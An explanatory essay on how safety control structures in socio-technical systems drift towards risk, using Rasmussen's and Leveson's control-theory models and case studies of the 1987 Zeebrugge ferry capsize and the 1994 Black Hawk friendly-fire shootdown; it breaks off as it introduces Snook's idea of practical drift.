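# How socio-technical safety controls drift over time, and the case for re-analysing them

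## Safety as a control problem

A socio-technical system, such as a ferry line, chemical plant or town water supply, is one whose behaviour depends on people and organisations as well as equipment. Such systems can kill people, and the main safeguard is a safety control structure, which consists of the levels of controllers, from legislators down to operators and machines, that together keep the system within safe limits. Two engineers, Jens Rasmussen and Nancy Leveson, argue that this structure tends to weaken over the years through local changes that look sensible to the people making them. This gradual movement towards higher risk is often called drift, though Rasmussen and Leveson usually call it migration. Part of their remedy is re-analysis, which means repeating the hazard analysis on the system as it is now, including re-examining the assumptions behind it.

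Rasmussen, a Danish researcher, studied how people perform in high-risk technology. He joined the Danish atomic research establishment at Risø in 1956 and ran its Electronics Department from 1962 to 1987, according to a memorial tribute from the US National Academy of Engineering. *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations* (Kant, 2016) reports his 1976 remark that anyone who took up the subject soon found himself rushing in where angels fear to tread. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) explains that his group began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous plants. After examining accident records, they went on to study the operators and their displays, then the people who prepare the operators' work, then managers, and finally turned to experts in law. He concluded that nobody could model the whole system by combining the models of each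 discipline, and he returned to control theory, now applying it at every level from parliament to the physical plant.

Leveson, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began in computer science and moved into safety. In her first week on a university faculty, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft phoned her about a "software safety" problem on a torpedo, and she agreed to look at it, though she told him she knew nothing about the subject. This led to STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the accident model she describes in *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011). She names Rasmussen's work among its foundations.

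### An accident in which nothing broke

Older methods of safety engineering treat an accident as a chain of failures, in which a part breaks or a person makes a mistake and each event causes the next. The natural defence is to make the parts more reliable and put barriers between the events.

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) recounts an accident at an English chemical plant where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water into its condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault appeared in the plant, the computer should leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm. When a signal arrived that a gearbox was low on oil, the computer did so. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase, so it stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted,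 and the reactor's contents escaped into the atmosphere.

Every component did what its specification required, so better components would not have helped. The plant lacked an enforced rule that water must flow whenever catalyst does. In STAMP, losses result from inadequate enforcement of rules like this one. Leveson grants in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that component failures still cause many losses, but she treats failure as one of several things a system has to control.

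### The control loop

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss when outside conditions are bad enough. A chemical plant that is releasing toxic gas is in a hazardous state even when the wind carries the gas away from a nearby town. The analysis focuses on hazards because designers can do something about the release but not about the wind. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, a condition that must hold to keep the system out of the hazardous state. If the hazard is two aircraft flying too close together, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum separation.

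A controller is any person, organisation or device that acts to keep a process within its constraints. A control action is anything the controller does for this purpose, such as sending a command to a valve, giving a work instruction or issuing a regulation. Feedback is information about the actual state of the process, which reaches the controller through a feedback channel. A process model is the controller's representation of the process, which is a mental model in a person and may be just a few variables in software.

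For control to work at all, Leveson lists four conditions, which she takes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby:

1. The controller has at least one goal.
2. It has some means of changing what the system does.
3. It contains a model of the system, or is itself such a model.
4. It has some way of finding out what state the system is in.

A thermostat meets all four conditions. It has a set temperature, a switch for the heater, a stored value for the room's temperature, and a sensor that keeps that value up to date. If the sensor sticks and the room's temperature changes, the thermostat keeps issuing commands that suit the stored temperature rather than the actual one.

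False feedback about a system's state has led to serious accidents. False signals from the Mars Polar Lander's landing legs caused its software to register a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. In several other accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators sent a command to a valve and received a signal that it had moved, but the wiring sensed only electrical power at the valve, which had not moved. Leveson cites a basic principle of systems theory: "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel".

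### From the legislature to the machine

The same loop repeats at every level of a safety control structure. For an American airline, roughly as Leveson draws such a system, Congress passes laws and funds a regulator. The regulator issues regulations and certificates, while courts, insurers and unions apply their own pressures. Company management turns these demands into a safety policy, standards and budgets. Operations managers turn those into work instructions, and crews, mechanics and automatic systems act on the aircraft. Measurements travel back up as sensor readings, maintenance logs, problem reports, audits, incident reports, public hearings and, on Leveson's list, accidents.

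Each middle level controls the level below it and is controlled by the level above, so Ashby's conditions apply to managers as well as thermostats. The manager of an oil refinery needs a model of how well the staff maintain the safety equipment and whether they follow the safety rules. The head of the oil company needs a less detailed model that covers every refinery. If the maintenance reports stop arriving or become inaccurate, the manager lacks reliable feedback, like the thermostat with the stuck sensor.

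A higher level can exercise control without giving detailed orders. It can set an objective and let the people below decide how to meet it, provided some feedback shows whether they are doing so. Delay also matters, because a standard can take years to write and practice may have changed by then.

Rasmussen drew these levels before Leveson did. In a later version, published with Inge Svedung in 2000, he described the social and organisational levels in terms of control but still traced events as chains, and he concentrated on operations and on what happens after a hazard is released. Leveson extended the control description to the technical system and to its design, put more emphasis on preventing hazardous states, and added a classification of the ways a control loop can go wrong. Her diagram has one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it. A channel connects the two,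 and it matters for drift because the manufacturer has to use it to tell customers what the safety analysis assumed about the conditions of use.

### The interlock

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method built on STAMP. The analyst names the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, looks for control actions that could be unsafe, and then works out how each could happen.

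Leveson illustrates safety as a control problem with a door that covers a high-energy power source. A person opens and closes the door by hand, and an automatic controller turns the power off when the door opens and on again when it closes. The hazard is human exposure to the energy source, so the constraint is that the source must be off whenever the door is not completely closed. "Off when the door is open" would be a worse wording because it leaves out the case in which the controller has no reading of the door's position.

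A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and Leveson and Thomas maintain that no fifth exists. Applied to the interlock's two commands, they give this:

| Command | Not given | Given | Given at the wrong time | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power off | The door opens and the power stays on | Not hazardous | The door opens and the controller waits too long | Not applicable |
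| Power on | Not hazardous | The power comes on while the door is open | The power comes on before the door has fully closed | Not applicable |

The last column is empty because both commands are momentary. The column would matter for an instruction that lasts, such as telling a pilot to climb away from another aircraft, because stopping the climb early could lead to a collision. Cutting the power while the door is closed would be a nuisance, but it is not a hazard because it exposes nobody to harm.

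Each hazardous entry becomes a constraint on the controller, such as a requirement to send the off command within a set number of milliseconds of the door opening. The analyst then works through the control loop to find how that constraint could be violated. If the power stays on after the door opens, the requirement may never have reached the programmers, or they may have coded it wrongly. The process model may show the door as closed when it is open. The off command may get lost on its way to the switch, the switch may jam, or the sensor may miss the door's movement.

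The best fix would be to run the circuit through the door, so that opening the door breaks the circuit. Leveson supposes that the designers have some practical reason to reject this, and adds a light that shows whether the power is on. People who open the door will assume that doing so has turned the power off. If the off command has failed, they will be wrong, and without the light nothing would warn them. The light needs its own analysis, because bulbs burn out and a dead bulb could be mistaken for a sign that the power is off. The designers might therefore let a lit bulb mean "safe", or use two colours.

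### What the light depends on

The light is meant to back up the interlock, but it does so only if it works and people look at it before they reach in. Over time, Leveson writes, operators may find ways round the light if it slows them down or they do not understand what it is for, and changes in the workplace may partly block it from view.

Suppose someone puts up a shelf in front of the light. The door, sensor, controller and bulb have not changed since the analysis, and each would pass a test. But a failed off command can now injure someone, because people can no longer see the light that would have revealed the failure.

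An example with invented numbers shows how this drift can go unnoticed. Suppose the door opens 2,500 times a year and the off command fails once in 10,000 openings, or about once in four years. If operators check the light 99 times in 100, and their lapses are independent of the failures, someone reaches into a live source about once in 400 years. If they stop checking altogether, it happens about once in four years. The risk has risen a hundredfold, but until the next failed command, operators who ignore the light notice no difference except that the work goes a little faster. Leveson and Thomas would distrust this arithmetic because they hold that human behaviour is not random in the way such probabilities require. The example somewhat supports them, since the risk rose because the 99-in-100 checking rate changed.

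A hazard analysis rests on assumptions about equipment, people and surroundings, and its result is valid only while those assumptions are true. The analyst who approved the interlock made no mistake, because the finding applied to a workplace where the light was visible and operators used it.

This is true of any method of hazard analysis, so it does not depend on STPA being better than its rivals. The evidence that STPA is better is thinner than its developers have sometimes suggested. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison it found all the accident scenarios the older methods found and many more. Eight years later, Leveson concedes that there are very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, the usual method in the process industry, and that the STPA teams in the published ones were often inexperienced. Leveson also says that analysts have tried STPA less on organisations, where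 most drift takes place, than on machines.

Real assumptions have stopped being true in much the same way as the one about the light. Leveson notes that the original hazard analysis for implanted pacemakers assumed adult patients who would lie quietly in the doctor's office while someone programmed the device. Then doctors began to implant them in children. The designers of TCAS, the system that warns pilots of an impending collision, assumed that traffic density would not exceed 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile for twenty years from 1990. They also assumed that airlines would train pilots to obey TCAS when it contradicted the air traffic controller. Leveson and Thomas report that one airline had not done so for a long time, and apparently nobody had the job of checking, when one of its aircraft was in a mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002.

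At Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, operators used ethylbenzene to warm up the reactors. It was assumed not to react with the catalyst because tests had once shown that it didn't. The catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests, although similar incidents had occurred at other Shell sites. In 2014 the ethylbenzene and the catalyst reacted during a restart, and the reactor exploded. Leveson, working from the Dutch Safety Board's report, finds that both designers and operators had believed a runaway reaction was impossible.

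A new catalyst recipe at least gives somebody an occasion to ask whether the old tests still apply, but a shelf in front of a light or a habit of not looking does not. Rasmussen also claims that changes like these are not random, because the pressure to save money and effort pushes work towards the edge of what is safe.

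## The Zeebrugge ferry: how local savings push work towards the safety limit

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sailed from Zeebrugge, in Belgium, for Dover with her bow doors open. A few minutes after she cleared the harbour wall, the sea flooded the vehicle deck, and she capsized and settled on her side in shallow water. The accident killed 193 people, according to *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, a summary on the British government's website. The inquiry's report, published that September, had confirmed 188 deaths.

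Mr Justice Sheen's inquiry for the Secretary of State for Transport easily established why the doors were open. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close them, was asleep in his cabin when the call to stations came. The bosun, his superior, was the last man on the vehicle deck, but he didn't close the doors because he had never thought of that as his job. The chief officer, who had to make sure they were secure, thought he saw the assistant bosun walking towards the controls and went up to the bridge. Captain David Lewry could not see the doors from there and had no light to show their position. Nobody reported a problem to him, and his standing orders required him to assume in that case that the ship was ready for sea.

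This type of ferry has an open vehicle deck along its full length, so lorries can drive on at one end and off at the other. Water on the deck runs to the lower side, and its weight lowers that side further, so more water follows.

The captain's process model was that the doors were closed, and only a report of trouble could correct it. If he heard nothing, the doors might be shut, or the man who should have shut them might be asleep. The dead bulb on Leveson's interlock was ambiguous in the same way. *Ferry Owners Take Blame for Disaster, Admit Errors*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that a lawyer for one of the crew called it "particularly incredible" at the inquiry's opening that the captain had no positive means of knowing whether the doors were shut.

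### Who could see what

Rasmussen drew the accident as a causal tree with six headings: vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, traffic scheduling and vessel operation. Under each heading he placed people who were trying to save money or time in their own part of the business. One side of the tree leads to a less stable ship and the other to a risky way of leaving port. Sheen's findings supply much of the detail.

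The designers calculated the stability of the ship as designed. The shipyard then added equipment, which made it heavier. Haulage companies sent lorries that weighed more than their papers stated. A haulier might know that one lorry was overweight but could not know how many others were. Passenger staff sometimes let too many people aboard on busy sailings, and masters had complained to the company about it.

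Reading the ship's draught would have revealed most of this extra weight, whoever had added it. Draught is the depth of the hull below the waterline, and it increases with the total weight aboard. Sheen found that the Herald's officers did not read the draught before sailing and entered fictitious figures in the log.

The other side of the tree begins with a difference between harbours. The company had built the Herald for the run between Dover and Calais, where ramps on two levels let vehicles drive onto both decks at once. Zeebrugge had a single ramp, which could not reach the upper deck at the highest tides. The crew therefore pumped water into tanks in the bow to lower the ship to the ramp. The pumps were slow, and on 6 March the ship left with its bow still about 0.8 metres lower than its stern. The berth's designers had worked with the local tides and the ships they expected, and the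 managers who moved the Herald to this route had to fill a timetable. Neither group had any obvious reason to think about how high a bow wave would rise.

Because the crossing to Zeebrugge took much longer than the one to Calais, the company reasoned that officers would have more time to rest and put one fewer deck officer aboard. The chief officer now had to see to the doors on the vehicle deck and be at his post on the bridge before the ship sailed. He could see that loading had finished, and he knew the crew on the bridge were waiting for him. The captain was aware of the time and could see the berth, but he could not see the doors from the bridge.

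Rasmussen argues that people in their daily work cannot judge the state of defences that depend on decisions in other departments. An investigator can link these decisions afterwards because the accident shows which ones mattered. In *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) add that such decisions are usually sound by local standards, and that often only the accident reveals any connection between them.

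The tree is less convincing as an account of that night. The Herald had about 460 passengers aboard, well below her legal limit, so overcrowding did not contribute to the capsize. Even a stable ferry of the same design would have been in grave danger with its bow doors open. The tree makes more sense as a map of the accidents that the company had made possible, including capsizes that never happened. Rasmussen's own caption refers to "possible accidents".

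Prosecutors later charged the company that owned the ferry and seven individuals, including Captain Lewry, with manslaughter. In 1990 the judge told the jury that there was too little evidence to convict the company or five of the seven, and the prosecution dropped the other two cases, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*. Under English law at the time, a court could convict a company of manslaughter only if an individual senior enough to be identified with the company was also guilty. That rule made it very hard to prosecute a danger to which many people had each contributed a little.

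### Three boundaries and two slopes

Rasmussen's general model starts from the premise that every job leaves workers some freedom in how they do it. Instructions never settle everything, because whoever writes them considers one task at a time, while the worker has several to do. People therefore almost never follow rules to the letter, and Rasmussen points out that civil servants can go on strike simply by doing so.

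Three boundaries limit this freedom. The organisation goes out of business if it crosses the first, and the work becomes more than people can or will do if it crosses the second. The third is the limit of functionally acceptable performance, past which the work is no longer safe. Within these boundaries people try things, such as changing the order of two steps, skipping a check on a busy day or handing a job to whoever is nearest. Rasmussen compares these small variations to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas.

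Two gradients give direction to the variation in how people work. Management normally creates a cost gradient by noticing and rewarding cheaper work. Workers find an effort gradient themselves, because they can feel which way of doing the job is easier. People keep the variations that save money or effort and drop the others, so work moves away from the economic and workload boundaries and towards the third, the safety limit. People who cross that limit and can step back have made an error and may learn where the limit is, but if they can't step back, there may be an accident.

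Rasmussen put no numbers on this drawing, but an invented example shows how even a weak slope can move practice a long way. Suppose each small change moves practice one step, and that 55 changes in 100 go towards the safety limit and 45 go away from it. After 100 changes, practice is on average 10 steps nearer the limit, but chance scatters the result by about 10 steps either way, so an observer could easily see no trend. After 2,500 changes, practice is on average 250 steps nearer, with a scatter of only about 50, although nobody chose to move it that far.

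Safety campaigns create what Rasmussen calls a counter gradient, which pushes back towards caution. They help people keep to a perceived limit that lies short of the real one, and the distance between the two is the margin for error. A campaign works only while it continues, because the pressures it opposes come from the work itself and do not stop. In the example, a campaign that brought the split back to 50–50 would halt the drift but not reverse it, and the drift would resume from the same point when the campaign ended.

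The model treats the boundaries as given and people as moving between them, but the safety control structure that maintains those boundaries can also decay.

### Why spare defences hide the movement

Designers of hazardous systems usually provide several safeguards, an approach called "defence in depth", so that an accident requires all of them to fail together. Rasmussen saw that when one safeguard lapses, the others still prevent the accident. The person who let it lapse therefore gets no more warning than the operators who ignored the interlock's light. He concludes that such defences are likely to degenerate systematically where pressure to save money dominates.

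Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four independent barriers stand between a daily operation and an accident, and that each fails one time in ten. The probability that all four fail together is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that three of them decay, one after another, until each fails half the time.

| Barriers that have decayed | Chance that all four fail | At one operation a day |
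|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | About once in 27 years |
| One | 1 in 2,000 | About once in 5½ years |
| Two | 1 in 400 | About once in 13 months |
| Three | 1 in 80 | About once in 80 days |

The risk has risen 125-fold. Even so, 79 days in 80 pass without an accident, and the chance of a whole month without one is better than two in three. A manager who judges safety by the accident record would have no reason to worry.

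The table also shows why nobody can locate the safety limit by looking only at their own work. The first lapse adds 0.0004 to the daily probability of an accident, while the third adds 0.01, 25 times as much, although the people responsible did the same thing. Rasmussen argues, without numbers, that how far one person can safely go depends on which defences other people have already let lapse.

Assuming that the barriers fail independently is optimistic, because one late ship can hurry everyone at once. Suppose no barrier has decayed and each still fails one time in ten on average. On one day in ten, however, everyone is rushed and each barrier fails 55 times in 100, while on the other days it fails 5 times in 100. The chance of all four failing on a given day is then about 1 in 110, which is nearly as bad as if three barriers had decayed. Checking each barrier's average reliability separately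 would not reveal this.

Ships run by Townsend Thoresen, the Herald's operator, had already survived this mistake. In October 1983 the Herald's sister ship, the Pride of Free Enterprise, left Dover with her bow and stern doors open because the assistant bosun had fallen asleep. Sheen learned of at least five occasions when a company ship had gone to sea with doors open. Managers knew about some of them and had not told the other masters. The Zeebrugge sailing differed because the ship also had a low bow and enough speed to push the bow wave over the sill.

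Counting each barrier's failures is a safer way to watch such a system than waiting for accidents. Rasmussen notes that designers of plants such as nuclear power stations assume somebody will do this, because they cannot learn from accidents that must almost never happen. In the invented example, a week of daily checks would almost certainly expose a barrier that fails half the time. On the Herald, the equivalent would have been a record, for every sailing, of who closed the doors and when.

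### Making the limit visible

Rasmussen doubts that managers can control drift by looking for departures from procedure, since departures are normal. He thinks the most promising approach is to identify the boundaries of safe operation explicitly, make them visible to the people working near them, and let those people practise handling them. He and Svedung later proposed also counteracting the pressures that push work towards the boundaries.

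A cheap lamp on the bridge could show a captain about to leave port whether the bow and stern doors were closed. The master of the Pride asked for one in 1985, pointing out that the bridge had no such indicator. Managers ashore passed his request around and wrote jokes on it. One asked whether the company didn't already pay someone to check the doors. Within days of the capsize, the company fitted lights on the Herald's sister ships.

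It is harder to name an equivalent of the lamp for the manager who moved the ship to another route, or for the one who decided how many officers it needed. The safety limit on their decisions depended on tides, pumps, working hours and what other managers decided. Rasmussen says analysts can state the preconditions of safe operation for tightly coupled plants with technical defences, such as power stations, but concedes that doing so for looser systems, at every level, was still a research problem. Ferries are among the looser systems, so his best remedy was least developed for his leading example.

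Rasmussen warns that if designers add margin instead, through stronger brakes or longer gaps, people will very likely adapt and use it up. He cites road traffic studies in which changes in behaviour offset some of the benefit of anti-lock brakes and separate cycle paths. The psychologist Gerald Wilde called this "risk homeostasis", meaning that people adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they perceive constant. Rasmussen, however, thinks drivers respond to how the car handles and keep a certain distance from losing control, without estimating any risk.

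On either account, the result can be worse than no improvement. Suppose that better brakes let people drive faster, and that they then have less time to recover once the car starts to slide. They are as close to the limit as before, but crossing it is more dangerous. Rasmussen therefore asks designers to consider what happens just beyond the limit as well as how far away it is. He also suggests that working close to a known limit may be safer and more productive than demanding a large margin that people will erode unpredictably.

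His examples show that compensation happens, but not that it usually cancels the whole gain. They also come from driving, where people feel the margin directly and can tell at once that the brakes are better. A ferry's crew cannot feel a stronger bulkhead, and may go on working as before. Compensation is more likely with a lamp on the bridge, because everyone knows about it. Once the captain has the lamp, the chief officer might stop checking the doors in person, leaving the company with one safeguard instead of the two it intended.

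### How much of it was cost

Rasmussen claims that court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl "demonstrate" a systematic migration towards accident under pressure for cost-effectiveness in a competitive environment. Rasmussen and Svedung repeat the claim almost word for word. Chernobyl is an odd example, since the Soviet Union ran it under central planning, without commercial competitors.

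The best evidence from Zeebrugge directly links commercial pressure to save time with a missing safety check. Sheen asked why the chief officer could not have stayed on the vehicle deck until the doors were shut, which would have taken less than three minutes, and answered that the officers always felt under pressure to leave as soon as loading was complete. In August 1986 the company's operations manager at Zeebrugge had written a memo telling staff to get full ships away 15 minutes early and to put pressure on the first officer if he was too slow. There is also evidence of pressure to save money. A chief engineer had asked for a faster ballast pump to deal with the low bow, but the company thought the price, about £25,000, was too high.

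Other parts of the story had little to do with competition. The assistant bosun fell asleep. The bosun was standing near the open doors and could easily have closed them, but he did not think it was his job. The lamp was cheap, and the managers who turned it down seem to have done so more because they thought it silly than because of its price. Sheen blamed a "disease of sloppiness" that ran through the company from top to bottom, and directors who did not understand their responsibility for safe management.

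The model has an effort gradient as well as a cost gradient, so it could also explain the bosun's lapse, since leaving a door for someone else to close saves a little effort. But this makes the model harder to test. If cost explains the hurried officer and effort explains the bosun, it is difficult to think of a lapse that would count against it. A proper test would compare door-closing on ferries under heavy and light commercial pressure to see whether it was worse under heavy pressure. A judge investigating one company after one disaster had no such comparison, and it is easy to construct a path to an accident once the outcome is known.

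There is somewhat better evidence of gradual change than of its cause. According to the Los Angeles Times, the inquiry heard at its opening that the crewmen responsible for the bow doors had increasingly failed to close them over time. The newspaper report gives no dates or counts, so it does not establish how fast this happened or whether it followed any change in the schedule. Sheen also found that officers had come to interpret one of their instructions more loosely. It required the loading officer to make sure the doors were secure when the ship left port, but officers took it to mean that they should see someone at the controls, ready to close them. On 6 March the chief officer did not meet even this looser requirement, because the man he thought he saw was still in bed.

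## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown: how rules and practice separate

On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. No friendly-fire incident involving US military aircraft has killed more people since the Cold War, according to TWZ's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare*. The Herald's officers had loosened one written instruction, but here the two services had spent three years adjusting how they worked, and often neither knew what the other had changed.

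The aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which a coalition set up in 1991 to protect Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq. Its fighters kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. Its helicopters carried people and supplies, mostly from Diyarbakir in Turkey to Zakhu, a village just inside Iraq. On 14 April the Black Hawks were taking coalition officers and Kurdish representatives much further, to the town of Irbil.

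### The safeguards

Friendly fire was a well-known hazard, and Leveson describes many controls against it. Fighters had to stay above 10,000 feet and helicopters below 400. No aircraft could enter the zone until fighters had searched it with radar. A daily order listed the flights, and pilots wore a summary of it on a small knee clipboard. Each aircraft carried a transponder, a device that answers a coded radio query to identify the aircraft as friendly. If the query failed, the fighter pilot had to identify the aircraft by eye. He also had to report it to the Airborne Command Element, an officer who represented the air commander and could call off an attack.

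That officer flew in an AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System), a converted Boeing 707 with a large radar on top, which acted as the area's control tower. Its en-route controller handled aircraft flying to and from the no-fly zone, and its zone controller handled those inside. Under the formal procedure, the en-route controller handed each aircraft over to the zone controller when it entered the zone.

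After the shootdown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff pointed out that the operation had flown for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident. His remark appears in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), in which Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO) reviewed the Air Force's investigation.

### The morning of 14 April

The helicopter crews called the AWACS as they entered the zone and then landed at Zakhu. Half an hour later they reported that they were leaving "Whiskey" for "Lima". The helicopters' radar returns faded in the mountains. The AWACS surveillance officer put an arrow on a supervisor's screen to mark where she had last seen them, but he did not respond, and the computer removed the arrow after 60 seconds. The en-route controller deleted the helicopters' last symbol a minute after the F-15s flew in. The supervisor later explained that they assumed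 the helicopters had landed and that they did not want to send commanders on the ground an inaccurate picture.

The F-15s had come to make the day's first search. Within two minutes the lead pilot picked up a low, slow contact on radar and got no steady friendly reply to his electronic queries. He reported the contact to the AWACS twice. The controller first answered "clean there", meaning that he saw nothing at that spot, and then "hits there", meaning that he saw a radar return. The controller would have said "paint there" for an aircraft he knew to be friendly.

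The lead pilot flew past at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side, and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. When test pilots repeated the pass for investigators, they could not identify the Black Hawks or see any of the six American flags on each. The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm, and the wingman said "tally two". He later claimed he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. Each pilot then fired one missile, and the encounter was over in about seven minutes.

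### Five gaps between the rules and the work

The zone controller did not know about the Black Hawks because the en-route controller had never handed them over. This was normal for flights to Zakhu, which spent only a few minutes inside the zone. The controllers testified that it did not seem worth transferring a helicopter and changing its frequency for so short a time. The arrangement worked as long as helicopters stayed close to the border. But the constraint required the AWACS crew to track every aircraft in the zone and tell the fighters about the friendly ones, and the process model of the controller who dealt with the fighters no longer included helicopters.

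It is unclear whether crews had ever worked differently. Leveson writes that the practice had "probably evolved" because it was more efficient, but she also finds that nobody had established handoff procedures for helicopters. The en-route controller testified that the procedures covered only fighters. If he was right, the crews had filled a gap in the rules with the easiest practice rather than abandoned a rule about helicopters.

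"Whiskey" (Zakhu) and "Lima" (Irbil) were Delta Points, code names that hid the helicopters' route from anyone listening in. The helicopter crews always used these names. A controller who knew the code would have realised that this flight was going deep into the zone, but the en-route controller did not know it. After the shootdown he looked for the card explaining the names and found it in another section of the aircraft. Since helicopters nearly always went to Zakhu, a controller would seldom have learned anything by looking a name up. An instructor who had seen helicopters beyond Zakhu testified that he had not thought it necessary to brief crews on the system.

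This left two process models wrong. The en-route controller thought the helicopters were near the border, and the helicopter crews thought he was following their route. It also weakened the constraint that fighters must know where every friendly aircraft is, because the daily order gave no times for helicopters and their radio reports were supposed to supply the missing information. Again, the controllers may never have used the system, rather than having stopped using it. Leveson says it had been in use since the operation began, but when the supervisor was court-martialled, his lawyers could not find one AWACS crew member at the home base who had ever used it. That finding helped the defence, but it is consistent with where the card was found.

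The helicopter crews also stayed on the en-route radio frequency inside the zone, so they could not hear the fighter pilots talking about them. Joan Piper, the mother of one of the dead, attended the hearings and wrote that, according to the operation's commander, a briefing had presented this practice to him as a safety measure. Many Army helicopters also lacked the fighters' newer radios, which hop between frequencies to defeat jamming. Fighter pilots had a list of aircraft for which they should switch to a plain mode, but the Black Hawk was not on it. The constraint that all aircraft in the zone must be able to talk to each other had therefore failed in two ways, and the helicopter crews did not know what the fighters were doing.

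About two years earlier, someone on the air staff had introduced a second transponder code for use inside the zone. The daily order announced the change, but the Army's copy came by a different route and omitted it. The Army crews believed they were using the right code, and their copy of the current order supported that belief. The AWACS controllers could see that the helicopters never used the new code but did not correct them.

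This is the best documented of the five gaps, but it may have made no difference. The president of the Air Force's investigation board concluded that the wrong code had prevented a reply to one of the fighters' two kinds of query. GAO disagreed, saying that with the settings the pilots described for some of their attempts, the fighters should have received a reply whatever the code. The AWACS was picking up friendly replies from the helicopters at the time, and nobody has explained why the fighters did not.

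The fifth gap was an official exception. Because the Army flew to Zakhu so often, its helicopters had permission to enter the zone before the fighters had searched it. Nobody told the fighter pilots, whose written orders still said no coalition aircraft would be there ahead of them. They had good reason to think that any aircraft they found on the first search did not belong to the coalition.

### Who believed what

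By the morning of the shootdown, the people controlling these aircraft had process models that contradicted each other, and most of these people had seen something that seemed to confirm their own model.

| Person | Belief | Actual situation | What supported the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-15 pilots | No friendly aircraft were in the zone | Two Black Hawks had entered about an hour earlier | The orders, the briefing and two radio check-ins, none of which mentioned helicopters |
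| Zone controller | He had no helicopters in his area | Two were flying through it | Nobody had handed any over |
| En-route controller | The helicopters were near the border | They were on their way to Irbil | Helicopters usually went to Zakhu |
| Helicopter crews | The AWACS was following their route | The crew had lost track of them | Controllers answered their calls |
| Airborne Command Element | The fighters would consult him before firing | They fired without doing so | Earlier pilots had consulted him |
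| Operation's commander | Every squadron received the helicopters' flight times | The F-15 squadron did not | His own squadron received them |

The commander's mistake is the most instructive for anyone designing feedback. He had flown on the Black Hawks dozens of times and heard the pilots report their positions by Delta Point. From a passenger seat, he could not tell that nobody at the other end understood the reports.

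The commander also flew with an F-16 squadron. F-16s often fly low, where they might collide with a helicopter, so that squadron's staff collected the Army's flight times. The F-15 squadron across the street rarely flew low and did not collect them. The commander saw helicopter times in his briefings and assumed that the official system had delivered them to everyone. The F-16 staff's workaround made their own pilots safer, but it also hid the system's fault from the only person who could have ordered a repair.

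Even ordinary words had come to mean different things to different people. The lead pilot announced that he was "engaged" before he fired. The Airborne Command Element heard the call and later testified that he took it to mean the fighters were going down for a closer look.

### When one part changes and the others do not

Leveson calls much of this asynchronous evolution, a term she takes from the French researcher Jacques Leplat. One part of a system changes, but other parts don't change to match. People may plan the change carefully but overlook its effects elsewhere, or a part may deteriorate. Her engineering example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which kept navigation software from Ariane 4 that relied on an assumption about the older rocket's flight path. Ariane 5 flew a different path and was lost shortly after launch.

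Inspecting the parts separately will not reveal this kind of fault. An inspector at the air headquarters would have found a properly issued order about transponder codes, and one at the helicopter base would have found crews obeying the order they had. To see the problem, someone would have had to compare the two copies.

The largest such change came in September 1991, when many of the operation's ground troops left and its air forces grew. Superiors told the task force to revise its operations plan to match, but investigators found no evidence that it did. The reorganisation removed the person who linked the Army's side with the Air Force's, and nobody else took on the duties. Some coordination continued until January 1994, when the last staff officer who seems to have worked on it also left.

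By the evening before the shootdown, the commander had personally approved the trip to Irbil, and the joint operations centre had the destinations in writing. The Army had sent the information up to headquarters, as it should, but no procedure existed for passing it to the people who scheduled and briefed the fighters.

Leplat also noticed that accidents cluster where two controllers share a process or where their areas meet. At one steelworks, a broken signal between the blast furnace and the transport department went unrepaired because each department was waiting for the other to fix it. Responsibilities were similarly unclear on the AWACS. The surveillance officer believed she had to identify aircraft only south of the 36th parallel, while the other controllers believed she was also responsible for unknown aircraft in the no-fly zone north of it.

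AWACS crews trained in Oklahoma and came to Turkey for about 30 days at a time. Because training and practice were expected to diverge, permanent instructors flew with each new crew on its first mission to explain how things were really done. The crew of 14 April was on its first mission, but one instructor was taking a break in the galley and the other was asleep.

It probably made little difference. According to testimony at the court-martial, one of the instructors had already told the crew about helicopters in the zone: "They're there, but don't pay any attention to them." He was accurately passing on a practice that was itself the problem. Training had not prepared the crew any better. They had one simulator session instead of two, with several members missing, and the exercise's list of friendly aircraft did not include Black Hawks. A year earlier the Secretary of the Air Force, Sheila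 Widnall, had written that peacekeeping missions needed no special training programmes because briefings before each mission were enough. Eflein, in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, calls this remark fatally inaccurate.

### Practical drift

In *Friendly Fire*, the best-known study of the case, Scott Snook calls the process practical drift, which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

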